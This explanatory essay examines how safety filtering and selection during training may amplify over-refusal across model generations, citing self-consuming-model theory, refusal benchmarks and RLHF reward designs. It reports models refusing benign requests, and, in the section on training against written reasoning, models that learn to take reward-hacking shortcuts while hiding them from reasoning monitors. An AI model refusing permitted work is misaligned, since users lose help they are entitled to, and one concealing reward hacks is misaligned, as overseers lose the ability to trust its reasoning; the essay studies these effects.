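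The result depends heavily on how uneven the checker is. If it kept examples of the topic 99% as often as the rest, the topic's share would be 9.1% after ten rounds. If it rejected them at the 26% rate at which Anthropic's early classifiers flagged graduate-level chemistry questions, the share would be about 0.5%.

### Self-consuming models

Researchers call a model self-consuming if it learns from its own output or that of earlier versions. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when someone selects the output before a model trains on it. In their example, an image generator offers four pictures and the user picks one. The chosen pictures end up in public datasets that later models train on.

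In their mathematics, the user sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like it. As K grows, the next model's distribution approaches:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

This is the selection formula with e^r in place of the chance of being kept and the average of e^r in the denominator. It applies to a safety checker if the benign texts the checker tends to reject have a lower reward. In the fertiliser example, the difference in reward is ln 0.9, or about −0.105.

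Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained only on selected output converges on the highest-reward samples it could produce at the start, and all others disappear. A small disadvantage therefore has the same final effect as a large one, but takes longer. If samples on one topic survive selection 90% as often as others, the ratio of that topic to everything else halves in under seven rounds. At 99%, halving takes about 69 rounds.

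Sixty-nine generations of a commercial model would take decades, but selection can also happen within a single training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score well on a reward fitted to human ratings, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, in the limit of large K, t rounds of selection are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. A developer who trains against a flawed checker with a small β might therefore produce in one run the same effect as many generations of filtering.

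Reference data, the original data that the developer adds back in each round, limits the drift. If the ratio of reference data to selected output is 1 to λ, and the user chooses between K samples, the paper bounds the distance (KL divergence) between the later models and the reference data by −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The bound applies only if λ is below 1/(K − 1), so even with two samples, more than half the data has to be original. The fertiliser example has λ = 4, far above this limit. Its settling point of 7.3% comes from solving the equation directly, which is easy with only two kinds of text.

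The results about selection assume that the reward never changes and that the model can reproduce any mix of answers exactly. They also describe average behaviour and ignore the sampling noise of a finite dataset. Language models don't meet the second assumption, which could help or hurt. A model that sees fewer answers about fertiliser may still learn to write them from other chemistry texts, or it may answer chemistry questions in general more cautiously.

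The paper's experiments used simple two-dimensional data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded images that a classifier recognised with high confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven over repeated retraining. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. A safety filter that is less confident about chemical text could similarly push chemistry out of a model's output, even without a rule against chemistry.

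Real data may protect less well against deliberate interference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who corrupt the selection of training data, and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) replaces the assumption of a fixed reward with human preferences that shift along with the system's output. This can cause preferences to drift and diversity to collapse. Its experiments used images and news text written by GPT-2, an early language model. Something similar could happen if a developer retrained the safety checker on the latest model's output. As harmless fertiliser answers became rarer, the checker would have fewer of them to learn from and might reject more of those that remained.

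The paper also gives a method for choosing what goes into the reference data and how much of it to use. In the fertiliser example, a small increase in the topic's share of the original fifth, from 10% to 13.6%, would keep its overall share at 10% indefinitely. But the developer would have to know which topics the checker is biased against, and by how much.

None of this shows that language models lose benign answers over successive rounds of safety filtering. The direct test would be to retrain a language model several times on text that passed a safety filter, and count how often it refuses benign requests after each round.

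### What real training has done

The evidence is better for a single round. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attribute this to the crowdworkers' ratings, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The crowdworkers may have judged each reply correctly, but the model generalized too broadly from their ratings.

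Replacing the crowdworkers with a model didn't remove the problem. After the critique stage of Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices become the training signal. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long on this signal could become overly harsh, or attach the same reassuring phrases to most answers. AI feedback may also favour refusals simply because of their wording. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guard models can treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Rewarding a model for a guard's approval may therefore teach it to refuse.

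In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) measured how strongly safety correlates with over-refusal in finished models. They generated new test prompts so that models couldn't have memorised them. The harmful prompts drew on documented incidents involving AI and other automated systems, and the benign ones used alarming language about harmless subjects from Wikipedia. Models that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

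The scores that Deniz and colleagues list for 24 models give a somewhat weaker correlation of about 0.77. Five of those models are from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, and all five score very high on safety and over-refuse often. Without them, the correlation is about 0.63, which is still substantial, but the headline figure partly reflects one company's training choices, repeated in five models.

A selection of the results shows how much models with similar safety scores can differ:

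| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.1% | 16.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0.0% |

Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training objectives cannot separate refusing harmful requests from refusing benign ones. That seems too strong, given that Gemma 3 4B handled over 90% of the harmful prompts safely and refused almost none of the benign ones. They also compare finished models that differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show that safety training caused the over-refusal, let alone that repeated training made it worse.

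### Refusals in web data

Selection can only favor refusals if a model produces some, and models may do so before any safety training. A base model has learned to predict text, mostly from the web, but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that several base models refuse some harmful requests. One suspected cause is that people post their conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants online, including the refusals, and later models train on them.

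If so, the loop can spread from one company's models to another's. A filter wrongly blocks a reply in one company's chatbot, the user posts the chatbot's apology to complain about it, and a different company's model learns the wording, even though neither company chose to train on filtered output.

However, people decline requests on the web too, and some developers add assistant-style dialogues to the data for their base models. Researchers could separate these causes by training otherwise identical base models on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, on later web text, and on the later text with chatbot transcripts removed. Even if transcripts were the main source, a base model's refusals of harmful requests would not be false positives. They would matter here only if the model also refused benign requests, or if later training amplified its tendency to refuse.

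### Training on written reasoning

A checker can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google found an example when it estimated the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacks in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Reward hacks are shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem.

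*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% over the run. Taken alone, this drop would look like better behaviour.

But the solutions themselves contained 26% more of the features associated with reward hacking. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it had learned to mention its shortcuts less often rather than to avoid them.

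If the total number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, it rose from 100 to roughly 126 for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and took 11 silently. By the end, it mentioned about 80 and took 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would therefore have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. The features are an imperfect guide to the number of shortcuts, but silent shortcuts would have increased unless the total fell by more than two-thirds.

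Cheng also quotes a comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google took as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

Repeated selection should produce this result whenever training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut earns the same reward for completing the task whether or not it mentions it, but is penalised only if it does, so training favours silence. A checker that penalised benign reasoning could have a similar effect on an honest model. To repair a crash in a web server, for example, a model may need to consider how an attacker would exploit it. If a checker penalised that analysis, the model might skip it and write a worse patch, or do the analysis without writing it out, leaving monitors with less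 to read.

OpenAI had found the same pattern more than a year earlier. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent. The company recommended against strong training pressure on written reasoning. Google similarly avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal, according to passages from its report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. If a developer never trains on a checker's verdicts, the checker's mistakes can't enter the model that way, although indirect pressure may still have some effect.

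Training can also make a model more likely to disclose what influenced its answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to report when hints in a question had influenced it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. Only 6% of the model's responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for a model without the first step. The improvement came mainly from disclosure, since the model reported the hints' influence 94% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure a model's behaviour separately from its disclosures, however they trained it.

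### Rewarding useful answers

The discussion so far assumes that only the checker's verdict decides what the next model learns, but developers can also reward usefulness. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one such method, which the company used to train GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method judges the answer instead, multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. A dangerous answer therefore scores near zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal loses points for being unhelpful.

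Multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score can make training favour full answers over refusals, even if the checker is no more accurate. In an invented example, the checker gives a safety score of 0 to a tenth of the full answers to a benign chemistry question, and 1 to the rest and to every refusal. On safety alone, full answers average 0.9 and refusals get 1, so training favours refusing. If full answers also get a helpfulness score of 1 and refusals get 0.2, the combined scores average 0.9 for full answers and 0.2 for refusals. If the combined score sets each reply's chance of being kept for training, a model that declined 10% of the time would decline only 2.4% of the time after one round.

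OpenAI reported that the method made models safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. It also found that the remaining failures were less severe and that the models were substantially more helpful. It saw these results both in comparisons of released models and in controlled experiments where the safety training was the main difference.

The over-refusal results from *SSP-Bench* in 2026 are more mixed. GPT-5 refused 7.2% of the benign prompts, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4o, which predates the method. But GPT-4o mishandled nearly a third of the harmful prompts, and GPT-5 only about 3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a fairer comparison because its safety score was almost the same as GPT-5's. It refused three times as many benign prompts as GPT-5, but it is also a much smaller model, so the difference can't all be due to the reward.

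Claude's results moved in the other direction, with refusals of benign prompts falling from 32.2% for Claude 3.5 to 3.2% for Claude 4.5. That drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that false positives inevitably build up from one generation to the next. But unsafe responses to harmful prompts also rose, from 0.7% to 6.8%, so part of the drop in refusals may come from greater permissiveness rather than better judgement.

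Other training methods also combine the two goals. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about safety, using a reward that balances safety against task completion. A developer can also directly penalise refusals of requests that people have labelled benign. This should work best on the kinds of request in the labelled set. For example, a penalty based on questions about killing Python processes may do little to prevent refusals when a student asks about toxins.

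Jordan's results on public tests fit that concern. Production models now rarely refuse XSTest's safe questions, which developers have had three years to train on, but they still refuse many of the harmless prompts in the newer FalseReject collection.
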